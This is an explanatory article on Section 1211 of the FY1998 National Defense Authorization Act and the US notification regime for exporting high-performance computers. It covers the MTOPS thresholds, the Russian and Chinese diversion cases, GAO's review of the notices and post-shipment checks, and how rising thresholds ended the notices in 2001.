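# Section 1211 of the FY1998 National Defense Authorization Act: prior notification for high-performance computer exports

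## Why did Congress require notice before computers were exported?

Congress passed Section 1211 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998 after American computers had turned up in Russian nuclear weapons laboratories. The Clinton administration opposed the measure, but President Bill Clinton signed it on 18 November 1997 as part of Public Law 105-85. It required companies to notify the Commerce Department before shipping computers faster than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second to about 50 countries that the United States considered military or proliferation risks, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Five agencies then had ten days to object, and a single objection meant the exporter had to apply for a license. Presidents later raised the speed threshold several times.

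### Licensing computers by speed

A fast computer is a "dual-use" good, with both civilian and military applications. A computer that forecasts the weather can also simulate a nuclear explosion. How much it helps a weapons program depends on which country has it. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a Congressional Research Service report (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), notes that the designers of the first atomic weapons used slide rules, and that simulations depend on data from real tests, which few countries have. A country with such data can use computing power to reduce or stop testing.

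The Commerce Department licenses dual-use exports through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), then called the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA), which consults the Defense, Energy and State Departments on sensitive cases. Because individual review takes time, the regulations also contain license exceptions. These let a company export without an individual license if the product, destination and buyer meet stated conditions, of which the main one for computers was speed.

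Officials measured speed by composite theoretical performance (CTP), which they calculated from a machine's specifications without running any program on it. The unit was the MTOPS, one million theoretical operations per second. In the technical note to Category 4 of the Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001), the score of a single processor is its rate of arithmetic operations, R, in millions per second, multiplied by an adjustment, L, for word length (WL), the number of bits in each number it works on:

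CTP = R × L, where L = 1/3 + WL/96

A 64-bit word gives an L of exactly 1, and a 32-bit word gives 2/3. A personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip can complete one floating-point operation per clock cycle, so R is 350. The chip's floating-point unit works on 80-bit words, so L is 7/6. Multiplying R by L gives 408.33 MTOPS, the official rating at the time. Where processors share a memory, the first counts in full and each additional one counts for three-quarters. Six of these chips in one machine therefore score about 1,940 MTOPS and seven score about 2,250, so a buyer might cross a threshold by adding one chip.

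The formula also gave inflated scores to chips that process short words quickly. Going from 32 bits to 16 lowers L only from 2/3 to 1/2, so a chip that does twice as many operations at the shorter length gets a higher score. Commerce cited this inflation when it adopted a different measure in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (Federal Register, 2006).

A fixed performance threshold becomes outdated as computers improve. In 1991 the regulations treated a machine of about 200 MTOPS as a supercomputer. Diamond pointed out in *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers* that an ordinary desktop reached that level by 1997. The Clinton administration had come into office sympathetic to manufacturers' complaints about outdated thresholds. According to Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*,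 the administration announced in 1993 that it would raise the supercomputer definition from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS, then settled for 1,500 after lobbying by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

### The four tiers of 1996

In October 1995 Clinton announced a much larger change, which took effect in January 1996. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, set out the new rules in *Export Controls* (1998):

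| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a license |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia | Never |
| 2 | 106, including Latin America, South Korea, Poland and South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or proliferation end users; above 7,000 MTOPS for everyone |
| 4 | Iraq, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Cuba, Sudan and Syria | Almost always, under a virtual embargo |

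The problem was sales to Tier 3 countries of computers rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS. A civilian university in Beijing could buy one without a license and a missile institute could not, but the seller decided which kind of buyer it had, and nobody in government reviewed the sale beforehand. Commerce approved 395 license applications for high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in fiscal year 1997, while exports of such machines to all destinations grew from 301 to 3,330. Tier 3 countries received only about one in eighteen of the computers sold under the new rules up to September 1997, but that was 220 machines, including 77 in China.

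A Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned provided the intellectual support for the change. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) examined the premises on which any control of computers has to rest. Its 1998 sequel, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, restates them: there must be security problems that people cannot solve, or can solve only in a degraded form, without fast machines; countries of concern must be able to pursue such work; and the machines must have features that make control feasible.

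Goodman and colleagues thought export controls were becoming unworkable, starting at the bottom of the market. To judge whether a computer could be controlled, they considered its performance, size, ease of upgrading, number of units sold, sales channels, and entry-level price. They argued that after a model has been on open sale for about two years, owners start replacing it and the maker loses track of where the old machines go. By this reasoning, machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable in 1995, and those of 7,000 would be by 1997. Many American military applications ran at about 7,000 MTOPS or at 10,000 and above, so 7,000 seemed a sensible threshold.

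When GAO reviewed the decision in September 1998, ten months after section 1211 became law, it agreed with the Stanford study on the direction of technology but on little else. GAO found no empirical evidence for the claim that the machines were uncontrollable. The study estimated that tracking becomes hard somewhere between 200 and several thousand units, and it did not estimate what control would cost. The departments had also asked for an assessment of what countries of concern could do with the computers, but the study covered only American uses. Its principal author told GAO that the government did not collect the necessary data. The executive branch then made no threat assessment of its own. Officials also could not explain why they required licenses for military buyers from 2,000 MTOPS when their main study held that computers below 4,000 were already uncontrollable.

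Commerce replied that GAO was applying an outdated Cold War idea of "foreign availability", the extent to which buyers can get comparable goods from suppliers outside American control. It also said that computing power was secondary in many military applications. GAO asked for the research behind this second claim, but Commerce provided only the Stanford study. GAO's own survey of manufacturers found that Tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions, because Japan and Germany had similar controls and China, India and Russia built only a few weak computers of their own.

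GAO's criticism shows that the administration relaxed the rules on thin evidence. It is less damaging to the Stanford argument, which was mostly about improper resale of American computers and users linking small computers into large ones. GAO could not determine whether improper resales had taken place, and a list of foreign manufacturers does not show whether they had.

### The shipments to Russia and China

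In January 1997 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, told the press that his ministry had acquired American supercomputers, four from Silicon Graphics and one from IBM. He said Russia would use them to simulate nuclear tests, since actual tests were banned.

The Silicon Graphics machines had gone in September 1996 to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two main centers for designing warheads. Each could run at 4,400 MTOPS if fitted with its full set of processors, according to *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*, a report by the Wisconsin Project, a research group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons. The company had shipped them under the license exception, understanding that the laboratory would use them to model water pollution from radioactive substances. An executive said Silicon Graphics had not known that Chelyabinsk was a nuclear site, but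 Commerce's 1995 guide for exporters listed the site's product line as nuclear weapons development. The Bureau of Industry and Security later announced that Silicon Graphics had pleaded guilty to two felony charges and agreed to pay a $1 million criminal fine, plus a $182,000 civil penalty that also covered violations involving other countries.

IBM's case was worse, because its Russian subsidiary knew who the customer was. According to the Justice Department's account, reprinted in the USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998), IBM applied in February 1996 for a license to sell an RS/6000 computer to Arzamas-16, the other main weapons laboratory. Germany, from which the computer was to be shipped, refused permission in May. At about that time the subsidiary opened separate talks with a Russian middleman called Ofort, and in September it sold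 Ofort sixteen RS/6000 Model 591 computers, with high-speed switches to connect them, for about $1.5 million. They reached Arzamas-16 by truck in early October, days before Commerce turned down the original application. A seventeenth computer, worth about $600,000 with its software, followed in February 1997, after Mikhailov's announcement. Diamond put the speeds of the Russian purchases known by the summer of 1997 at 4,400 and 10,000 MTOPS, the second of which exceeds even the civilian limit.

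Miller (1998) reported in the Washington Post that the subsidiary had told IBM headquarters the computers were for oil field research. The subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and received the maximum penalties, $8.5 million in criminal fines and $171,000 in civil penalties. Russia refused to return the computers, though it later moved sixteen of them to a civilian computing center under an agreement with the US Department of Energy.

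The Chinese case involved Hong Kong, which was in Tier 2, while mainland China was in Tier 3. In February 1997 Sun Microsystems exported an E5000 server of about 2,700 MTOPS, which at that speed needed no license for Hong Kong. In its charging letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security, then called BXA, alleged that the shipping papers named a Hong Kong reseller, Automated Systems, as the final recipient when it was actually the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, a military end user on the mainland. It also alleged that a Sun employee altered an end-use document before the company handed it over under subpoena. The institute taught courses in missile and rocket technology, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sun Microsystems, Inc. Settles Charges over Unlicensed Exports* (2003). Sun and two subsidiaries paid $291,000 to settle this and other charges, without admitting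 or denying them, and the reseller paid $22,000.

### From the Spence-Dellums amendment to section 1211

Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project told Congress that the 1996 rules had created a "dishonor system" that gave exporters a reason not to look closely. In April 1997 his organization proposed to a House subcommittee that a license be required for every computer above 2,000 MTOPS bound for Tier 3. Floyd Spence, the Republican chairman of the House National Security Committee, and Ronald Dellums, its senior Democrat, took up the idea as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The House adopted it on 19 June by 332 votes to 88.

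The sponsors argued that companies often lacked the intelligence needed to tell civilian buyers from military ones in China or Russia, and that the government had it. William Reinsch, the Under Secretary of Commerce who ran export controls, disagreed, telling a Senate subcommittee in June that companies had generally had little difficulty identifying military users. But Commerce's own record somewhat supports the sponsors. Reinsch conceded that the department had published few names of suspect buyers because doing so could expose intelligence sources. It had named two before the hearing, Ben-Gurion University in Israel and Bharat Electronics in India, and it added thirteen on 30 June.

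The known cases fit their argument less well. Silicon Graphics could have identified Chelyabinsk-70 from a government handbook, and a duty to notify would very probably have stopped that sale, because someone in Washington would have recognized the name. IBM's subsidiary already had the information it needed. A firm that knowingly ships without a required license can also skip a notice, and papers listing Hong Kong as the destination would not have triggered one.

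In the Senate, Republican Thad Cochran and Democrat Richard Durbin offered a similar amendment and lost. Senators instead approved a substitute from Rod Grams that kept the existing system and asked GAO to study it. The vote was 72 to 17, according to Diamond. House and Senate negotiators had to reconcile the two chambers' versions over the following months. On 27 October, while the bill was still pending, the New York Times revealed the sale of the sixteen IBM machines, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversy Over Russia Supercomputer Purchase* (1997). Until then, the public had known of only one IBM computer in Russian hands.

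Vice President Al Gore, National Security Advisor Samuel Berger and budget director Franklin Raines lobbied key members hard against the House language, according to the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*. Berger called it an unacceptable limit on the president's authority over foreign policy and threatened a veto. He also warned that ten-day reviews could cause a "bureaucratic logjam". The Wisconsin Project answered with Reinsch's export figures, which implied about two notices a week. GAO later counted 220 machines in some twenty months, or about 2.5 a week. That volume did not yet suggest a logjam, although sales to Tier 3 had nearly tripled between fiscal years 1996 and 1997.

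The House had wanted to require written approval before each sale, but the conference compromised and let a sale go ahead unless an agency objected within ten days. It kept Grams's GAO study as section 1214. Section 1213 required Commerce to check on every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it reached a Tier 3 country, and under section 1211 the president could raise the threshold only 180 days after sending Congress a report justifying the new level. The White House still objected strongly, but a spokesman said that the computer provisions would not cause a veto. According to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened*, Clinton signed the bill after two veto threats.

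Five days before Clinton signed the act, Reinsch told the House National Security Committee that the requirements were "unrealistic both philosophically and procedurally". He expected them to waste inspectors' time, burden the intelligence agencies with routine license work and send business to foreign manufacturers. GAO's survey the following year gave little support to his point about foreign competition. His complaint about timing was stronger, because half a year was a long time to keep the performance threshold fixed in an industry where a desktop had caught up with the supercomputers of six years earlier. The administration had asked for a waiting period of 30 to 60 days. Two days after the signing, Reinsch told the Wisconsin Project that everyone would soon see the "absurdity" of the provision, but promised that Commerce would implement it faithfully.

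## How did the notification procedure work, and what did it catch?

Section 1211 added a short government review to the exporter's own judgment of a buyer. Subsection (a), as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 50*, requires an objection to be in writing and to come from the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) or of the Commerce, Defense, Energy or State Department. Subsection (b) applies the procedure to the countries that were in Tier 3 on 10 June 1997. Under subsection (c), the sale is authorized if no objection is made within ten days. Commerce set out the working details in a rule issued on 3 February 1998, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998).

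### One sale, step by step

Before the law, an American company could ship a 4,000 MTOPS server to a bank in Shanghai after deciding for itself that the bank was a civilian buyer. Under the new rule, it first had to file an "NDAA notice". This was the ordinary license application, Form BXA-748P, with "Other" marked as the type of application. The company could leave the boxes about supporting documents blank. Commerce estimated that the form took 52.5 minutes to fill in.

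The review period began when Commerce registered the notice in its electronic system, which it would not do if the form was incomplete. If Commerce registered this notice on Monday 2 March 1998, it had 24 hours to send it to Defense, Energy, State and ACDA. Commerce then had to receive any objection within nine days, by 12 March. On 13 March, the eleventh day after registration, the company could telephone Commerce's tracking system to confirm that nobody had objected, and then ship. Within 30 days of the export, the company had to send Commerce a report naming the carrier, the machine's model or serial number, and a contact at the bank. The same procedure applied to parts that the seller knew would raise an earlier machine above 2,000 MTOPS, so a buyer could not avoid review by ordering a slow computer and adding processors later.

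In ordinary licensing, a request for more information or a check on the buyer abroad could pause the review period. Nothing could pause it under the notification procedure, so an agency that still had doubts on the ninth day had to either let the export proceed or object to get more time. This probably encouraged objections based on weak suspicions, although the amended statute allows only an official at the Assistant Secretary level to object for the Defense Department.

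An objection took away the license exception but did not forbid the sale. Commerce then turned the notice into a license application, gave it a new number and could ask the exporter for more information. This often caused a serious delay. Approvals for Tier 3 countries routinely took more than ninety days, according to *High Performance Computers*, a Commerce Department account of the controls in force in 1998.

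Even after the agencies cleared the sale, the exporter still needed a license if it knew that the bank would pass the server to a missile institute. The agencies could judge only what was on the form and in their own files, and Congress had not meant to relieve sellers of responsibility for what they knew. For the same reason, a company that knew its buyer was military could not file a notice and had to apply for a license directly. Anyone selling a machine above 7,000 MTOPS also had to apply directly. Between January 1998 and mid-March 1999, manufacturers filed 146 direct applications. Commerce approved 53, denied 9 and returned 84 without a decision.

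### What happened to 938 notices

In a September 1999 report for the House Committee on Armed Services, GAO traced all 938 notices from the rule's first day to 19 March 1999. Agencies cleared 828 and objected to 101, about one in nine. The remaining nine were incomplete.

| Country | Notices | Cleared | Met an objection | Then licensed | Then denied | Then returned without action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
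| China | 503 | 442 | 59 | 9 | 3 | 47 |
| Israel | 95 | 82 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Russia | 94 | 91 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| India | 39 | 18 | 21 | 6 | 2 | 13 |
| Others | 207 | 195 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| All | 938 | 828 | 101 | 16 | 6 | 79 |

ACDA raised 59 objections, Defense 55, State 14, Commerce 3, and Energy none. These add up to more than 101 because two agencies sometimes objected to the same sale. The figures probably understate how often agencies agreed, since Commerce told GAO that an agency will often not object once another has.

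Most objections arose from a suspicion that the buyer had military or proliferation ties, and the largest identifiable group concerned Chinese telecommunications buyers. Of ACDA's 59 objections, 39 were to sales in China, and 29 of those involved telecommunications. ACDA officials told GAO that such buyers had close ties with China's military, so the computers could improve its command and control. Commerce was less suspicious of the industry. In the Bureau of Export Administration's *Commerce Report* (1999), Reinsch described telephone companies, banks and insurers as legitimate businesses that inspectors were disturbing for no good reason. The notices could not settle this disagreement, because a telephone network that carries civilian calls may also carry military ones.

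Agencies objected to 21 of the 39 notices for exports to India, by far the highest rate for any country. Most of these objections followed from the sanctions that Clinton imposed in June 1998, after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. Before then, agencies had objected to sales to Indian research institutes and government bodies that might have diverted the machines to missile or nuclear work.

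The State Department also objected on foreign policy and human rights grounds to two sales to Chinese public security bodies and one that would have passed through an intermediary in Serbia. Commerce thought this was an improper use of the procedure. In its guidance, the National Security Council had told agencies to say whether a sale risked diversion to a military or proliferation use, but State believed this did not rule out other reasons. The statute supports State's position, since it requires only that an objection be in writing.

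Only 22 of the 101 sales that drew an objection received a decision. All 16 licenses required the buyer to get Commerce's approval before re-exporting the computer and to follow a security plan, and required the exporter to verify delivery and installation. The six denials included sales to Chinese research institutes reportedly engaged in military or proliferation work and to Indian buyers involved in missile programs.

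Commerce returned the other 79 applications without action. GAO counts these as blocked, because the objection still stood and the exporter could not legally ship without a license, but the reasons for the returns varied. Some exporters missed a 30-day deadline to supply further details, typically about the buyer, the people with remote access to the machine, or the firm that would install it. In other cases the customer canceled the order or changed the proposed use. Some exporters withdrew the application and sold the same customer a computer below 2,000 MTOPS, which needed neither a notice nor a license. Commerce had no system for tracking whether returned applications were resubmitted, though a licensing officer told GAO that very few were.

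Eighty-five proposed sales did not go ahead as proposed, but this does not mean that 85 dangerous buyers went without a computer. A customer who accepted a slower machine lost some computing power, but perhaps not much if it could link several machines together.

Notices then came in much faster. At a hearing on 28 October 1999, published as the House Committee on Armed Services' *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports* (2000), Reinsch said Commerce had received just over 2,500. That was roughly 1,560 more than GAO's 938 in about seven months, or some 210 a month, compared with 70 a month in GAO's period. Reinsch put the objections at 205, or 8 percent, and later in the same testimony at 189. Of the sales that drew objections, Commerce had approved 28, denied 9 and returned 139, so it still blocked far more by returning applications than by denying them. In fiscal year 1999,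 according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000), it returned 113 applications that had begun as notices, worth $16.8 million, and denied five, worth $0.6 million.

### Would the sales have gone ahead anyway?

Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project, who had helped inspire the law, told the October hearing that the process had "performed brilliantly". He named some of the sales it had stopped. Digital Equipment Corporation had wanted to sell a $348,000 computer to the Harbin Institute of Technology, which by his account makes rocket casings for China's long-range missiles, and a $250,000 one to the Nuclear Power Corporation of India, whose reactors produce plutonium outside international treaty limits. Silicon Graphics had proposed to supply the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research, part of India's nuclear program. Milhollin argued that without the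 law, weapons programs would already have been using these machines.

Reinsch said the exporters in the nine denied sales would probably have applied for a license from the start, given who the buyers were. In his view, they didn't have to decide whether to apply because they had to file a notice anyway. He would not discuss individual buyers because the law barred him from doing so in public.

This reply is hard to reconcile with Commerce's rule that an exporter who knew a buyer was forbidden must apply for a license, not file a notice. If the companies did not recognize these buyers, the notices stopped sales that would otherwise have gone through. If they did, they were filing notices in place of the required license applications, and the law had made them lazier. Silicon Graphics had sold to Chelyabinsk-70 even though a Commerce handbook identified the site, which makes the first explanation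 at least as likely as the second. Reinsch conceded that companies had failed to apply for licenses in the Russian cases.

GAO ran a better test than Milhollin's list by comparing the notices that drew objections with the unlicensed exports of January 1996 to September 1997, when only the sellers vetted buyers. It found nine proposed sales to customers who had already received a high-performance computer without a license: four in China, four in India and one in Israel. Commerce approved one of the nine and returned the other eight. Commerce pointed out that nine was only 2.61 percent of the earlier unlicensed exports. GAO accepted the figure but said the cases showed that the process was identifying suspect buyers.

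The Indian cases weaken GAO's point. Agencies objected to those four because of sanctions that did not exist when the first machines were shipped, so they do not show that the sellers had misjudged anything. The other five buyers were four Chinese telecommunications companies and universities that agencies thought might divert computers to military or proliferation work, and an Israeli university with possible links to proliferation. These five cases show that officials and exporters judged some of the same buyers differently, but not that the officials were right, since nobody reported how the earlier machines were being used.

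The counts also include proposed sales that never closed. Reinsch explained that exporters often filed notices for such deals, and that only between a quarter and a third of notices led to a shipment. If the blocked notices were like the rest, GAO's 85 would correspond to about 21 to 28 computers that would have left the country. This estimate is rough, because the ratio varied over time and sellers may have been more or less serious than usual about the sales that drew objections, but it is a better starting point than 85.

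Deterrence is even harder to measure, because a deterred sale would produce no notice. Agencies objected to only three of 94 proposed sales to Russia, the country whose weapons laboratories had prompted the law. The number may have been low because the laboratories had stopped trying to buy from American companies, because the companies had become more careful while prosecutors pursued IBM and Silicon Graphics, or because buyers with something to hide were using middlemen, as Arzamas-16 had done.

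Some sellers did hold back. Dan Hoydysh of Unisys, speaking for an industry coalition, told the hearing that companies selling through chains of distributors could not name the final user at the time of export, which the rule required. He said they had given up sales or made their products less capable to get below the threshold. Reinsch said that at least one manufacturer had decided not to market its faster personal computers in Tier 3 at all. GAO's figures leave out the cost of these lost sales, and there is no reason to think that the lost customers were mainly weapons programs.

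Milhollin put the burden on government at three or four notices a day, when Commerce was handling about 40 applications of all kinds. Reinsch, who had predicted in 1997 that everyone would soon see the provision's absurdity, now conceded that "it does work effectively at low volumes", but complained that hundreds of notices had been arriving each week since late August.

### Visiting the machines

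Section 1213 also required Commerce to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported to a Tier 3 country after 18 November 1997, whether or not the sale had needed a license. The law set no deadline for these post-shipment verifications, but Commerce had to report on them to Congress each year and explain why it had not done any that were missing.

Pairs of enforcement agents inspected the computers on trips of two or three weeks, or commercial officers at American embassies did the inspections. They noted the serial number, looked for upgrades, and asked who could reach the computer remotely and for what purpose. Under the guidelines, they were also supposed to consider whether the site's security seemed too strict for an ordinary business. A "favorable" result meant an official had seen the machine and found nothing inconsistent with the license or license exception.

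In the first year, which ended on 17 November 1998, American companies exported 390 such computers to Tier 3 countries, and Commerce completed checks on 104, or 27 percent. It checked 21 of 33 in Russia, 20 of 29 in India, 42 of 82 in Israel and 1 of 191 in China.

The Chinese government had refused such visits for years on grounds of sovereignty. In June 1998, at the time of Clinton's summit in Beijing, Commerce and China's trade ministry reached an arrangement that allowed some visits. It was not legally binding and did not cover earlier shipments, so 105 computers were excluded. Another 82 went to China after June without the Chinese end-user certificate specified in the arrangement, because Commerce did not require exporters to obtain one until February 1999. These 187 computers made up almost two-thirds of the 286 that went unchecked worldwide, and Commerce told GAO that trying to visit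 them would be futile.

China restricted checks even on computers that qualified for them. GAO told a Senate committee in May 2000 that China treated American requests as non-binding and insisted that one of its own ministries conduct any check. American embassy staff could attend only by invitation, and China would allow no check more than six months after a computer arrived. In practice, China did admit an American official, and the Bureau of Export Administration credited its representative in Beijing with the first post-shipment visits in the country.

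The numbers improved in the second year. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Increase in Computer Exports and Verifications* (1999) reports that Tier 3 countries bought nearly 700 high-performance computers that year, of which China bought 473. Officials made more than 240 visits, including 46 in China, where they met no problems. The visits in China still covered only about one for every ten machines sold there that year. By October 2000, Commerce had completed 100 checks in China, most of them on high-performance computers, according to the bureau's *Commerce Department Completes 100th End Use Check in China* (2000).

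Commerce described all 104 checks completed in the first year as favorable, but that total left out a check in which officials found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user in violation of American rules. Commerce opened an investigation and classed the check as incomplete. Reinsch later told the House committee that the two computers were not in China, but would not say publicly where they were. The case is the clearest evidence that the visits could catch problems, and visits are best suited to catching this kind, in which a computer has reached the wrong user.

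Reinsch's main objection was to visiting every machine. A bank that bought five servers over a year could expect repeated visits, while a country that could not accommodate every visit could choose which machines Americans saw. He argued that if his investigators could pick a few doubtful sites in China, they would at least learn something from a refusal. Under the law they could not, because everyone knew that the full request was impossible to meet. This argument is good, and it is strongest for China, where the selection mattered most. His department's related claim, that the visits drew agents away from more important work, was weaker, because when GAO asked for examples of other checks dropped for lack of resources, Commerce could not identify any.

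Inspecting every computer, or choosing better which ones to inspect, would not have shown what they were calculating. Energy Department officials told GAO that a user could easily conceal this, and that finding out would require experts to examine the machine's internal data, which was expensive and intrusive. Stephen Bryen, who had run the Pentagon's technology security agency, said at the October hearing that nearly all the powerful computers in China were on networks, so a weapons institute could run its calculations on a machine in a toy factory. Inspectors asked about remote access but had little means of checking the answers without examining the data.

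## Why did the threshold keep rising, and was the law repealed?

By October 1999 a single chip could exceed the 2,000 MTOPS notification threshold. Manufacturers told GAO that Motorola's 400-megahertz G4 scored 2,469 and AMD's 700-megahertz Athlon 2,130, so a company might have to notify Commerce before shipping an ordinary desktop to Egypt. This probably accounts for much of the heavy volume of notices that Reinsch described that month. Clinton had announced a first increase in July, and others followed about every six months until 20 March 2001, when exporters no longer had to file notices. The statute itself still appears in copies of the US Code from 2024 and 2026.

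### How the president could raise it

Under section 1211(d), as printed in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, the president can set a new notification threshold after consulting the reviewing agencies and sending a report to four congressional committees. The report must address the extent to which computers between the old and new thresholds are available from other countries, "all potential uses of military significance" at the new threshold, and how those uses would affect national security. It does not have to reach any particular conclusion, so a president could raise the threshold even after finding no foreign supply. The president does not need Congress's approval. The main constraint is a waiting period, during which Congress could pass a law to stop the change.

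The president has less freedom to change the list of countries. Removing a country requires a separate report and a 120-day wait. The law also forbids removing any nuclear-weapon state outside NATO, or any country that has not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and whose ratification is required for the nuclear test ban treaty to enter into force. China and Russia must therefore stay on the list under the first restriction, and India, Israel and Pakistan under the second. Neither restriction covered Estonia, Lithuania or Bulgaria, and all three were removed.

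Congress amended these provisions three times. In October 1998 it specified which Defense Department officials could object to a sale. In October 1999 it made post-shipment verification follow the notification threshold. Without this change, Commerce would have had to keep visiting every computer above 2,000 MTOPS, however high the notification threshold rose. Two months before the 1999 amendment, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) had warned exporters that they would probably have to report the intended uses of computers that no longer needed a notice. After the amendment, the reporting level rose with the notification threshold, first to 6,500 MTOPS on 23 January 2000.

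The third amendment, in the defense act for fiscal year 2001, cut the waiting period from 180 days to 60 for any threshold reported to Congress on or after 30 October 2000. The longer wait had made thresholds outdated by the time they took effect. A threshold of 12,500 MTOPS took effect on 14 August 2000, eleven days after Clinton had announced an increase to 28,000. The 28,000 threshold took effect on 26 February 2001, when Commerce was already allowing exports of up to 85,000 MTOPS without a license.

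### From 2,000 to 190,000 MTOPS

The waiting period applied only to the notification threshold. Commerce could raise the license threshold for civilian buyers immediately, and it usually did. Until October 2000, Commerce kept the license threshold for military buyers equal to the notification threshold.

| In force from | License threshold, civilian buyers | License threshold, military buyers | Notification threshold |
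|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | None |
| 3 February 1998 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 August 1999 | 12,300 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 23 January 2000 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| Early 2000 | 20,000 | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| 14 August 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| 13 October 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 12,500 |
| 19 January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 12,500 |
| 26 February 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 28,000 |
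| 20 March 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 85,000; notices end |
| 2002 (announced in January) | 190,000 | 190,000 | 190,000; no notices |

*All figures are in MTOPS and apply to Tier 3 countries.*

The increase in early 2000 was one of the smaller ones. The Bureau of Export Administration raised the civilian license threshold to 20,000 MTOPS and scheduled increases in the other two thresholds for 14 August, 180 days after Clinton's 15 February report to Congress.

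In October the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) abolished the distinction between civilian and military buyers. The distinction had rested on a judgment that eight-processor computers were harder to obtain and assemble than four-processor ones, and the agencies no longer believed this. Buyers working on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles still needed a license.

### Why the notices stopped

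Exporters had to file a notice only for computers fast enough to exceed the notification threshold but slow enough to ship without a license. When the notification and licensing thresholds met, no computers were left in that range. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001), notices ended on 20 March because exporters of anything above 85,000 MTOPS would be applying for a license anyway.

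Suppose a company wanted to sell a 50,000 MTOPS computer to a bank in Shanghai. In December 2000 it needed a license. From 19 January 2001 it could file a notice instead and wait ten days for objections. From 20 March it could ship without telling the government beforehand, provided it knew of no forbidden use. A 100,000 MTOPS computer required a license on all three dates.

The notices would have ended a few weeks earlier if Commerce had left the October rule unchanged. Under that rule, the two thresholds were to meet at 28,000 MTOPS on 26 February. By raising the license threshold to 85,000 in January, Commerce kept them apart until the new 60-day wait had passed. The law's main procedure therefore ended as a side effect of the timetable for raising thresholds, without a vote in Congress to end it.

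### Faster chips and the question of supply

As in 1996, the administration argued that it could not control computers that anyone could buy or assemble. In 1999 it based the new thresholds on Intel chips due by mid-2000. A computer with four of the expected 750-megahertz Pentium III Xeon processors would score 6,250 MTOPS, just under the new notification threshold of 6,500. One with eight would score 12,251, just under the civilian license threshold of 12,300. The administration set the August 2000 levels the same way. The 28,000 MTOPS level was slightly above the 26,000 MTOPS of an eight-processor machine expected in early 2001.

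GAO accepted that computers were getting faster but disputed how widely available they were. American manufacturers told GAO in 1998 that they had not lost any sales in Tier 3 countries to foreign competitors. GAO's 1999 review found that American companies and their partners still dominated the market, and that Clinton's report implied more foreign competition than the evidence supported. GAO also questioned whether customers could upgrade to eight processors on their own, because three of the largest sellers said buyers first had to return to the company to have the chips modified.

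American companies, not foreign manufacturers, were the main source of supply. They could ship chips of up to 1,900 MTOPS to civilian buyers in China and Russia without a license, and the circuit boards and other parts needed for four- and eight-processor machines were also largely uncontrolled. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told GAO in 1998 that the United States was helping to create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts. The administration treated this availability as a fact about the market, although it resulted from its own export policy. To make computers controllable again, the administration would have had to restrict chips sold in enormous numbers, most of them to harmless customers.

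GAO's strongest complaint was that nobody had defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". When GAO asked for definitions, Commerce replied that the terms required judgment. The Defense Department said that four- and eight-processor computers would sell in the millions, but an industry study it had used put sales for 2000 at about 550,000 four-processor machines and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor ones. Even these numbers are far above the Stanford researchers' limit for tracking, which was several thousand units at most. By that standard the administration was right that both kinds of machine were uncontrollable, although it had not shown its reasoning.

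### Linking small computers into large ones

The administration had a better argument in clustering, which means dividing a calculation among many networked computers. If each computer is below the threshold, none needs a license. An advisory committee told Commerce in May 1999 that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, confirmed this in February 2000. The civilian license threshold was then far below 70,000 MTOPS.

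In December 2000 GAO concluded that controlling individual machines was ineffective. An Indian computer center on Commerce's list of buyers that raised proliferation concerns was already advertising its own cluster design. GAO also criticized Clinton's two reports of that year for discussing clusters without telling Congress that they could exceed the new thresholds. GAO said that acknowledging this would have shown that the controls did not work.

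On balance, this criticism supports raising the thresholds. If a weapons institute can build a 70,000 MTOPS cluster, refusing it a single 13,000 MTOPS computer accomplishes little, unless the single computer does something the cluster cannot. Some specialists thought it did. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were easier to build than to operate. Without software from a manufacturer, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data between machines by hand. An October 2001 Defense Department analysis found that a cluster did not match the capabilities of a stand-alone high-performance computer.

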